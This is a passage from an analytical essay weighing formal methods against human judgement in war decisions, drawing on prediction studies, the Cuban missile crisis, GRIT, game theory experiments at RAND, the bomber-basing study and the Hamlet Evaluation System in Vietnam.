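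The Harvard Crimson also reports that John Kain, a Harvard professor, thought Forrester exaggerated how strongly available housing attracts newcomers. If the 1,000 homes attracted only 100 households, 77 per cent would still have work (7,800 out of 10,100), and many of the original residents would have better homes. A computer can calculate either outcome correctly, but somebody has to find out why people move to know which calculation to use. Forrester's method did not establish this, because he built his models from what experts believed rather than fitting them to statistics. He admitted that a model was only as good as the expertise behind it.

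Another critic, Gregory Ingram, complained that Forrester never explicitly defined his criteria for judging a programme, though Forrester had claimed that his four programmes ranged from useless to harmful by almost any criterion. If a family moves to the city from somewhere worse and takes one of the new homes, the city's employment rate falls, but the family may be better off. Anyone who counts the migrants' gain could call the programme a success, and a more accurate model of the city would not prove them wrong.

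Other researchers tested how much Forrester's conclusions depended on his model. In *Public Policy Conclusions from Urban Growth Models* (1972), Leo Kadanoff and Herbert Weinblatt simulated programmes of training, job creation and housing clearance in several models, including Forrester's original model of a single city. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975), Allen, at RAND, examined Forrester's later, larger model of population, pollution and resources, and concluded that Forrester and his colleague Dennis Meadows overstated its suitability for making policy.

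Later experiments supported his claim about intuition. In 1989 John Sterman, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the results of a game in which teams ran a simulated chain of beer suppliers. Deliveries took several weeks, so players who saw their stock fall ordered too much, then had to pay to store it when it all arrived. Their costs averaged about ten times those of a simple, steady ordering policy. People seem to handle delayed feedback badly. A computer can correct for that in a game with written rules, but it would need the right model to do the same for a city or an arms race.

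### When formulas predict better than experts

Forrester gave no figures for how often intuition failed, but the psychologist Paul Meehl had already compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) covered about twenty studies in which both had predicted the same thing, such as which students would get good grades or which prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

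In mechanical prediction, a parole board might take the records of 1,000 people it has released and find out which facts about them went with reoffending. It might give two points for each earlier conviction and one for being under twenty-five, and discover that 60 per cent of those with more than five points reoffended. When a new prisoner comes up for parole, a clerk adds up the points. An expert using the clinical method would instead read the file, perhaps talk to the prisoner, and form an impression.

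The largest general comparison of formulas with experts is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, which combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on how large a difference counts as substantial. Grove and Meehl had earlier counted the results of 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The formula did clearly better in 64, the experts in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64.

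In about half the studies, the experts did no worse than the formula, so the evidence does not show that trained judgement is useless. But a formula costs far less than a psychologist, which is a good reason to use it for routine predictions when the two do equally well.

Later reviews found much the same. Aegisdottir (2006) and her co-authors examined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, and in the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than the practitioners. Kuncel (2013) and his co-authors compared the two methods in hiring and college admissions. When employers used a formula to combine information about applicants, the correlation between their predictions and later job performance was about 0.44, against 0.28 when they used their own judgement (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

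Kuncel's explanation is that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. An interviewer may notice that an applicant is evasive, which no formula would detect by itself. But the interviewer may give evasiveness great weight on Monday and hardly any on Friday, while a formula weights it the same every time. This suggests letting people gather the facts and a formula combine them.

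In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of how New York City judges decided which defendants to release before trial. They trained a program on past cases and estimated that, if it had chosen whom to jail, crime by released defendants could have fallen by up to 25 per cent with the same number in jail. This was a simulation, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly got around this gap in the data by comparing strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases.

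Only a few of these studies concern politics. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, began asking experts for political predictions in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts made about 82,000 forecasts, typically by giving the probabilities that something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average they did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than the experts, and statistical models did better still.

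Tetlock also found large differences among his experts. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything by one big theory. From 2011, American intelligence agencies funded forecasting tournaments in which he and his colleagues identified volunteers who did well year after year and found that a short training course improved accuracy. So even in politics, some human error comes from habits that people can change.

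### Why nuclear crises are different

A formula needs many similar cases with known outcomes. The parole board could calculate its points because it had 1,000 prisoners, judged them on the same few facts and knew which ones had reoffended. With ten prisoners, its points would mostly have reflected chance.

There have been perhaps a dozen serious crises between nuclear powers, depending on what counts as serious, and they were not much alike. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, tanks faced each other across a street. In the Kargil war of 1999, India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. It is hard to say which facts about one crisis a formula should carry over to the other.

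None of these crises ended in nuclear war, so statisticians cannot compare crises that did with crises that did not. A formula that always predicted "no nuclear war" would have been right every time but useless for telling a dangerous crisis from a safe one. The record does not prove that crises are safe, either. If there had been ten crises, each with a 26 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be 0.74^10, or about 5 per cent. That is unlikely but still plausible, so ten peaceful endings cannot rule out a risk as high as one in four. Showing at the same level of confidence that the risk was below 1 per cent would take about 300 crises without a nuclear war.

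The outcomes of rejected options are also missing. If a president decides against an air strike, nobody learns what the strike would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but they could look at similar cases handled by more lenient judges. That comparison isn't available for presidents, because no second president faces the same crisis.

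The studies since Meehl support using formulas where there are thousands of records, as there may be for the failure rate of a radar component. The lack of wars to learn from is as bad for human experts as it is for formulas, so the studies do not support trusting a general's instinct over a formula in a nuclear crisis. Political scientists later tried to get around this lack by having computers count thousands of smaller hostile acts.

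### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers spent almost a week secretly discussing what to do, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

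People on both sides made many errors. In September, American intelligence analysts had judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, since it had never done so anywhere comparable before. Khrushchev believed he could install them without the Americans noticing in time. Many of Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. They thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were more than 40,000, and they did not know that these troops had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

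A computer would not have corrected these particular mistakes. If its operators had entered 10,000 troops and no short-range nuclear weapons, it would probably have calculated the result of an invasion more neatly than Kennedy's staff could, but it would still have underestimated the danger.

The worst day was 27 October. An American spy plane on an Arctic flight strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Over Cuba, a Soviet missile battery shot down another American plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. At sea, American warships dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a member of the crew, later said that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other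 veterans have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

Kennedy's response to the lost plane counts against a simple mechanical rule. A few days earlier he and his advisers had agreed that if a missile battery shot down an American plane, the United States would destroy that battery. When it happened, Kennedy held back to leave time for another exchange with Khrushchev. A machine following the agreed instruction would have attacked, as the president had approved. An advocate of the machine could answer that the instruction was badly written and should have told it to find out first whether Moscow had ordered the shot, but nobody had thought of adding that beforehand.

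The crisis does support the part of premise 2 that concerns haste. Kennedy and many of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. His brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course. Having several more days helped them, and a machine that decided faster would not have given them that time.

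Kennedy's advisers had also changed how they worked by the time of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis, who introduced the idea of groupthink, compared the crisis with the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, which many of the same men had approved eighteen months earlier. In 1962 they split into smaller groups, attacked one another's plans and sometimes met without the president so that people would speak more freely. Janis thought this was why they did better. If he was right, a government can reduce human error by improving how people argue, without replacing them with machines.

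It is harder to say how much of the restraint was luck. Thomas Schelling thought that states compete in such crises by making a "threat that leaves something to chance", letting the danger of an accident grow until one side gives way. In a study with Reid Pauly, McDermott argues that how this works depends on leaders' self-control, resilience and tolerance of risk. The crisis might have ended differently under a less patient president, or if Arkhipov had not been on board the submarine. The restraint of 1962 is evidence that people can stop short of war, but a government could not count on having the same people in place the next time.

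### Osgood's rival remedy

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, agreed that fear and rivalry distort judgement. He thought people under great tension see fewer choices and assume the worst about their enemy, so each side regards its own missiles as defensive and the other side's as proof of aggression. He wanted to lower the tension until people could think properly again. Two decades later, in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983), he was still quoting the 1955 manifesto in which Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war.

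The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports how he explained the idea to Tocsin, a student disarmament group. The arms race itself gave him hope, he said, because it showed that each great power was geared to respond to the other. If a hostile move brought a hostile answer, a friendly move might bring a friendly one. He set out the method in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it GRIT, for "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction". It goes roughly like this:

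1. A government announces that it intends to reduce tension, and describes its first small move before making it.
2. It makes the move on the date it gave, without waiting for a promise from the other side. The move must be one that the other side can see for itself, and must leave the government able to retaliate if attacked.
3. It invites the other side to do something in return, without insisting on what.
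4. If the other side responds, the next move is larger. If it does not respond, the government keeps making small moves of different kinds for a while.
5. If the other side tries to take advantage, the government resists firmly at that point and goes no further, and then returns to the small moves.

Each step allows for a suspicious opponent. Leaders who expect a trick will ignore a promise, but they will find it harder to ignore a move that the other side announced and then made. Announcing the move beforehand also makes it look less like a retreat under pressure. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* has since proposed GRIT for the war in Ukraine.

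GRIT is a set of rules, but no machine could carry it out as it stands, because somebody has to judge whether a Soviet speech counts as a response and how much larger the next move should be. It also takes months, so it can't help a president with ten minutes left to decide about a missile warning. It could only make such warnings rarer and false ones less believable. Its weakest point is probably the size of the first moves, since a move small enough to be safe may also be too small to convince anybody. An opponent could also accept a series of them and give nothing back.

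The events of 1963 looked like a trial of the method. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within weeks the Soviet Union stopped jamming American radio broadcasts, and the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

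The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who had proposed a similar strategy, called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that the Soviet Union had matched one American move after another, and that the improvement slowed in the autumn when the American moves did. He thought Kennedy had tried only part of the strategy, and that the results fitted the theory's predictions.

The improvement has other possible explanations, however. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders only eight months before. Their governments had been negotiating about a test ban since 1958, and both had completed large series of tests in 1962, so neither lost much by pausing. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling openly with China, which gave it a reason to want better relations with the West. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to test ban talks in Moscow,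 so some of the improvement came before the move that supposedly caused it.

Etzioni's account could still be partly right, since a government with good reasons to cooperate may still need a signal that the other side will too. Laboratory experiments give this some support. In the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold found that people playing games in which they could cooperate or cheat cooperated more with a partner who announced friendly moves and then kept to them. But those players risked only small rewards, and 1963 is a single case with several possible causes. The thaw also did not reduce the number of weapons. The American stockpile kept growing and reached about 31,000 warheads in 1967.

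## Did game theory and systems analysis make decisions about war more rational?

Premise 3 of the argument for the machine is that a formal procedure errs less than human judgement. The formal procedures American strategists relied on most after 1945 were game theory and systems analysis, which compares whole policies or weapon systems by modelled cost and effect. Both worked well when people agreed on the aim and could measure progress towards it, as when planners had to supply a city by air or protect bombers on the ground. They worked badly in Vietnam, where it was unclear what to measure.

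### Expected utility and the minimax rule

A game theorist needs a number for every outcome. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get such numbers from a person's choices. Suppose a president prefers victory to a truce and a truce to defeat. An analyst scores victory as 100 and defeat as 0, then asks what chance of victory would make war as attractive as the truce. If the president says 70 per cent, the truce is worth 70. The analyst then works out the war's expected utility by multiplying the score for each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A war with a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of defeat is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, so this president should accept the truce.

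The figure of 70 reflects one man's preferences. A conscript might answer 99, and neither answer would be wrong under the theory. The theory also doesn't supply the 60 per cent chance of victory, which has to come from another source.

The minimax rule applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1954 O. G. Haywood, a former Air Force officer, used it to analyse a decision from the Second World War. Early in 1943 a Japanese convoy was about to sail from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea. It could go north of the island of New Britain, where the weather was bad, or south, where it was clear. Either way the voyage took three days. The American general George Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his search aircraft. The table gives the number of days he could expect to bomb the convoy:

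| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 | 2 |
| Kenney searches south | 1 | 3 |

Kenney wants a high number and the Japanese commander a low one. They can reason as follows:

1. Kenney looks for the worst result in each row. It is 2 if he searches north and 1 if he searches south.
2. He picks the row with the better worst result, which is north. This guarantees him two days.
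3. The Japanese commander looks for the highest number in each column. It is 2 if he sails north and 3 if he sails south.
4. He picks the column with the lower maximum, which is also north. Kenney then gets no more than two days.

Both guarantees come to two days, so neither commander could do better by changing only his own choice. In the actual battle, Kenney searched north, the convoy sailed north, and Allied aircraft sank most of its ships.

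Sometimes the guarantees do not meet. Suppose aircraft searching in the north would need an extra day to find a convoy in the south, so that the top right number is 1. Kenney can now guarantee himself only one day, while the Japanese commander can only be sure of holding him to two. Von Neumann's answer was to choose at random, with carefully chosen odds. If Kenney searches north with a probability of two thirds, he can expect the same result whichever way the convoy goes:

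- Convoy north: 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3
- Convoy south: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3

No other odds guarantee him as much. In 1928 von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a solution of this kind.

The Kenney example suited the method unusually well. The two sides wanted opposite things, days of bombing were a fair measure of what both cared about, and the map and the weather report supplied the numbers. But Haywood did his analysis eleven years after Kenney had reached the same decision without it, so the case does not show that the rule can improve on a good general's judgement.

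The clearest successes came in supply. The mathematician George Dantzig developed linear programming, a way of finding the best use of limited resources, which Amadae notes is mathematically equivalent to the theory of two-person zero-sum games. Military planners used it for problems such as the Berlin airlift. In a review of a recent history of these methods, Kun (2026) retells how a team of human computers spent 120 person-days testing Dantzig's procedure on the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet. The exact answer was $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler had already reached $39.93 through good judgement and informed trial and error, though nobody could have known how close he was without the calculation.

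Dantzig later described trying the method on himself when his doctor told him to lose weight. He used a computer at RAND to find the most filling diet within a calorie limit, measuring how filling a food was by its weight without water. The result was a diet that included 500 gallons of vinegar a day, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. The arithmetic was right, but Dantzig could see at once that the answer was absurd. A general choosing between war plans would find a similar mistake much harder to notice.

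### The prisoner's dilemma

In a zero-sum game the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. The superpowers did, since both would lose by a nuclear war. In 1950 Merrill Flood and his RAND colleague Melvin Dresher devised a game in which the players' interests partly coincide. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its familiar story, about two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess against each other. Amadae describes how strategists applied it to the arms race. In the table below the numbers are invented, and the first in each pair is the value to the United States:

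| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Soviet Union disarms, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. The United States does better by arming in both cases, and so does the Soviet Union. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both disarmed.

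Neither government has miscalculated, so faster computers would only bring them to the same bad result sooner. An enforceable agreement would help, but as Hobbes pointed out, sovereigns have no judge above them to enforce one.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real people would end up at what theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. In the arms race above, that means both arming. They had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times. Armen Alchian was an economist and John Williams was a mathematician at RAND. They couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw what the other had done. Alchian's winnings, in cents, come first:

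| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The theory predicted that both players would defect in all hundred rounds. A player who defects in round 100 can't be punished later, so both should defect in that round. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they should defect in round 99 too. The same argument applies to round 98, and so on back to the first round. If both had defected every time, Alchian would have won nothing and Williams 50 cents.

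Alchian and Williams did not play as the theory predicted. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated in 68 of the 100 rounds and Williams in 78, so they cooperated together in between 46 and 68 rounds. Colwell puts the figure at about 60 per cent. If it was exactly 60 rounds, Alchian won 40 cents and Williams 65, so both did better than if they had followed the theory.

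Both men kept notes as they played. Williams saw the value of cooperating before Alchian did. Alchian began cooperating after about ten rounds but still defected now and then because his share was smaller, and Williams punished him in the next round. "The stinker," Williams wrote after one defection. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

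In a story reprinted by Econlib (2013), the economist Barkley Rosser says that John Nash, whose equilibrium the players had ignored, was so upset that he reportedly gave up working on game theory. This is hearsay, and Nash's written comments on a draft of Flood's report, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), give a different impression. Nash pointed out that people who cooperate over many rounds may still be right to defect in a single one. He doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also noticed that if the players do not know which round will be the last, cooperating until the other player defects, and defecting ever after, can be an equilibrium.

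That defence rescues the theory but limits what it can predict. If the game may always continue, constant cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can constant defection, and the players can no longer work out from the mathematics which to expect. The superpowers were in this position because their rivalry had no known last round.

Two colleagues playing for pennies are also weak evidence about governments. Subjects in informal experiments that the mathematician Howard Raiffa ran at about the same time did not follow the backwards argument either, whether or not he had taught them the theory. But *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) found that recent experiments had produced little cooperation, and traced the conflicting results to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. How people play seems to depend a good deal on how the experimenter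 sets up the game.

Flood concluded that game theory needed additions. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reports six experiments and suggests a rule that bargainers split the difference. The *Review of The Irrational Decision by Benjamin Recht* quotes the historian Robert Leonard, who found that systems analysts at RAND valued game theory for drawing attention to opposing intentions and the credibility of threats, not for numerical solutions to strategic problems.

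### The bomber-basing study

The most admired systems analysis of the period was *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and three others at RAND studied where the Air Force should base its bombers from 1956 to 1961. In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to send most of its medium bombers overseas when a war began, to be close to the Soviet Union. The report considered together the distances from a base to four places: the targets, the best points to enter Soviet defences, the source of supplies, and the places from which the Soviet Union could attack the base.

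A bomber based in Europe has a short flight to Moscow, but Soviet bombers have an equally short flight to its airfield. A planner therefore has to weigh the fuel saved by basing bombers in Europe against the safety of keeping them at home.

The team compared four ways of basing bombers. In two, the bombers operated from overseas bases, either close to the Soviet Union or further back. In the other two, they were based in the United States and refuelled on the way, either from tanker aircraft or on the ground at overseas airfields. The team tested each arrangement in the same hypothetical campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet aircraft attacked the bases.

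Tankers were very expensive. A B-47 bomber could attack targets 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Using tankers to extend that distance to 3,600 miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. The whole campaign cost 3.2 times as much with refuelling in the air as with refuelling on the ground. Permanent overseas bases were too exposed, and a few atomic bombs could have destroyed most of the aircraft on them. Five sixths of the planned bases were within a hundred miles of the sea, where they would get very little warning of an attack.

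Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and have them land overseas only to refuel. Few bombers would be on the ground at an overseas base during an attack, because each spent little time there. Adding a refuelling base raised the three-year cost of a wing of bombers by about 15 per cent, whereas operating the wing from overseas raised its peacetime cost by more than 50 per cent.

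The team admitted that it did not reliably know what Soviet forces would be able to do in 1956, so it recalculated the losses for different numbers of Soviet bombs and different chances of getting them through. The overseas bases looked acceptable only if Soviet strength was low and stayed low. This approach makes the study stronger, because its main conclusion did not depend on guessing one number correctly.

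Bombers in the United States were not safe either. With the defences planned for 1956, a surprise attack aiming 120 bombs at the bomber force could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If the bombers had enough warning to fly away, the loss fell below 20 per cent. The team recommended that a continuous statistical analysis of unidentified aircraft on the radar should trigger the evacuation automatically. It suggested setting the threshold low enough to trigger an evacuation two or three times a year.

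In an automatic evacuation a machine does act, but this is much easier to defend than an automatic launch, because crews who take off by mistake can land again. The team also wanted to separate the plan for evacuating the bombers from the plan for sending them to attack.

The Air Force took RAND's work seriously. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, asked for faster results in 1952, and RAND briefed its findings widely across the service. By the time the full report came out, the Air Force had adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers. It is hard to say how much RAND influenced this decision, since the growing Soviet stockpile was already pushing the Air Force in the same direction.

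The solution also soon became outdated. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) said that these defences would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with almost no warning. Two years later, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended fifty further measures to protect the bombers.

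The team had not asked whether the United States should plan to destroy Soviet industry, which was for the Air Force to decide. It had also left out what overseas bases meant to their host countries. In 1959, Wohlstetter made a similar case against relying on such bases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* replied that missiles on them would threaten the enemy, who would have to destroy those missiles before attacking the United States. In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter answered that he considered the bases indispensable. He said he had examined only one of their uses, and that their political and economic roles lay outside his paper. That was a fair answer, but a government deciding whether to close a base would have to consider all of its uses.

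### McNamara and Vietnam

Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to become Secretary of Defense in 1961 and brought systems analysis into the centre of the Pentagon. He put Charles Hitch, a RAND economist, in charge of the budget, and Alain Enthoven, another economist from RAND, ran the analysts.

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and Wayne Smith estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise the figures only to 39 and 77 per cent. McNamara used such estimates to resist demands for a larger arsenal. They showed the point at which extra warheads would add little destruction, but they did not establish how much destruction would deter the Soviet leaders, who might have been deterred by the loss of Moscow alone.

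In Vietnam the analysts had no agreed measure of success. Capturing territory meant little, because the army usually left again. The generals counted enemy dead, hoping to kill soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Officers whose careers depended on the count had a reason to inflate it.

McNamara also wanted to know how much of the countryside the South Vietnamese government controlled. From 1967 the Hamlet Evaluation System estimated this every month. American district advisers graded about 12,000 hamlets from A (best) to E (worst) on eighteen indicators. Half concerned security, such as guerrilla activity, and half development, such as schools and health care. A computer combined the grades and printed summaries and maps.

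In an extreme invented case, a hamlet gets a D on all nine security indicators and an A on all nine development indicators. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, its average is (9 × 2 + 9 × 5) / 18 = 3.5, halfway between a B and a C, although the guerrillas are strong there. Counting a clinic as much as a night attack is a judgement about the war, and somebody reading only the final grade would not see it.

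The advisers also couldn't observe whom the villagers would support if they had to choose, which mattered most. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese. Many had dozens of hamlets to grade and relied on local officials, who wanted good results. A hamlet might be quiet because the guerrillas had left or because they controlled it so completely that they didn't need to fight.

At the end of 1967 the system rated about two thirds of the population as relatively secure. A few weeks later, in the Tet offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. The system's defenders could reply that it mainly graded rural hamlets and was not meant to predict an attack on cities. The ratings did fall after the offensive. The system was probably better at showing trends than the security of any one place.

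A later version replaced the advisers' overall impressions with 169 questions. A computer combined the answers into a score between 1 and 5 and rounded it to a whole number before printing it. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin used this rounding to compare hamlets that were almost the same, such as those scoring 2.49 and 2.51, which appeared as a 2 and a 3. The scores were only advisory, but the economists found that rounding a hamlet's score down led to more bombing, which strengthened the communist insurgency there.

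By the early 1970s the ratings listed the great majority of the population as under government control. In 1975 the North Vietnamese army defeated South Vietnam with tanks and artillery in less than two months. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, the collapse in Vietnam did much to discredit the "action intellectuals" who had promised that their new rationality would bring victory everywhere.

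Enthoven and Smith, by contrast, argued that Washington had used too little systematic analysis in Vietnam. Their office had questioned the strategy of attrition because the enemy started most of the fighting and could limit its losses by fighting less. This was a good argument, and it required figures, but the government continued with the strategy even though it had the analysis available.

McNamara came to doubt that reason was enough. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), he wrote that he and his colleagues had been terribly wrong about Vietnam. In *The Fog of War*, Errol Morris's 2003 documentary about him, he said that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational during the Cuban missile crisis and still came close to destroying their societies. He concluded that rationality would not save us.

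He did not give up on numbers, however. Another of the film's lessons is to get the data, and in the memoir he still described quantification as a way of making reasoning more precise, though not reasoning about morality or love. His complaint about Vietnam was largely that nobody had asked the basic questions, such as whether the fall of South Vietnam would really endanger the West, which a better hamlet survey could not have answered.

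### The quarrel over the numbers

The mathematician Anatol Rapoport knew game theory as well as the strategists did. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that its vocabulary kept them from noticing the moral choices they were making. He also objected to their probabilities, since there were no past nuclear wars from which to estimate them. If a strategist guesses that the chance of war is 10 per cent and multiplies it by millions of deaths, the result is no more reliable than the guess.

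In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that deterrence theorists presented political opinions as technical findings. An analyst who compares five missile forces by the cost of deterring an attack has already decided to rely on deterrence. The comparison leaves out disarmament, so the experts have settled the matter before voters who would prefer disarmament can debate it.

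Herman Kahn, a physicist who became RAND's best-known writer on nuclear war, wrote much of what critics disliked. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table of possible outcomes, from 2 million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred years. Below it he asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. Kahn meant to show that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and that a government could save tens of millions of lives by preparing. When critics complained of his icy rationality, he asked whether they would prefer a warm, human error.

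Kahn was right that 20 million deaths are far fewer than 80 million. But concluding from his table that a war with 20 million deaths would be tolerable requires a judgement about what the war would be for. The table's recovery times were also very uncertain, since no country had ever lost half its people and its major cities in a day.

Thomas Schelling used analysis to argue that a missile hidden in a submarine, which can destroy a city but is hard to attack, is less dangerous to peace than an accurate missile sitting in the open. A government with exposed missiles may feel it must use them before it loses them. Without such analysis, someone guided by horror alone might first ban the weapons that kill the most civilians, which could make war more likely by leaving both sides with weapons that reward whoever attacks first.

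The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schelling's argument is about how a government that already has nuclear weapons can make them less dangerous. Rapoport and Green wanted the public to decide whether that government may threaten cities, which his argument does not address.

### Does game theory favour fighting a nuclear war?

Amadae argues that actual American nuclear policy is "nuclear utilization targeting selection", or NUTS, which means preparing to fight and prevail at every level of nuclear war, and that game theory supports it. Most people think the policy is mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each side holds nuclear weapons in reserve to answer a nuclear attack. She starts from the familiar problem that an enemy may not believe a deterrent threat if nobody would gain by carrying it out. By the logic of game theory, she argues, the government must therefore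 prepare for a war it would have some reason to fight, meaning one it could hope to win.

She illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a poison the next day. The poison would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would get the money before the time came to drink, and would then have no reason to drink it. Since you know this at midnight, you cannot sincerely intend to. A government that threatens pointless revenge seems to have the same difficulty.

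The weak point of the argument is its conclusion that deterrence requires a plan to win, because there are two alternatives, both frightening. One is Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Leaders do not have to promise deliberate revenge, because an attack might set off retaliation that nobody fully controls. An enemy who sees even a 10 per cent chance of losing its cities has a strong reason not to attack, whether or not revenge would be rational. The other is Kahn's imaginary Doomsday Machine, which would retaliate automatically, leaving leaders no choice to make.

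Amadae's argument also depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right game. Its numbers assume that each side would rather dominate the other than live in shared safety. She says herself that such preferences fit an aggressor. Suppose instead that both governments value mutual disarmament at 4 and being the only one armed at 3:

| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States disarms | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
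| United States arms | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better to match what it expects the Soviet Union to do, whether that is arming or disarming. Mutual disarmament has become an equilibrium, but each side has to trust the other to disarm. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the superpowers' rivalry partly in these terms. Schelling described surprise attack in a similar way. A householder with a gun surprises an armed burglar, and although both would prefer the burglar simply to leave, each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

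The choice between arming and disarming changed because two payoffs changed, and game theory doesn't provide the payoffs in either table. To choose between the tables, a government would have to know what Soviet leaders wanted, which was the main thing American hawks and doves disagreed about.

Game theorists also found support for cooperation within the prisoner's dilemma. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another for many rounds. Rapoport entered the simplest program, called Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both that tournament and a second, larger one.

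Amadae acknowledges some of this. She names Schelling, Jervis and the political scientist Steven Brams as game theory experts who wanted smaller arsenals, but says that their position has not held up within the theory. She also accepts that domestic politics and the weapons industry may have contributed to American policy. Her argument is more convincing about how strategists could justify preparing to fight a nuclear war than about why governments did so, since military planners were listing Soviet targets before most of them had heard of the prisoner's dilemma.

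### What computing inherited

In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht traces these methods to the present. He describes how mathematicians of the 1940s, trying to design computers as ideal rational agents, came to treat every decision as a statistical question of risk. Some of their methods became ordinary engineering tools. Kun singles out Recht's account of simulated annealing, a technique that improves a design by trying random changes and accepting some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. In the 1980s it helped engineers decide where to place components on a microchip.

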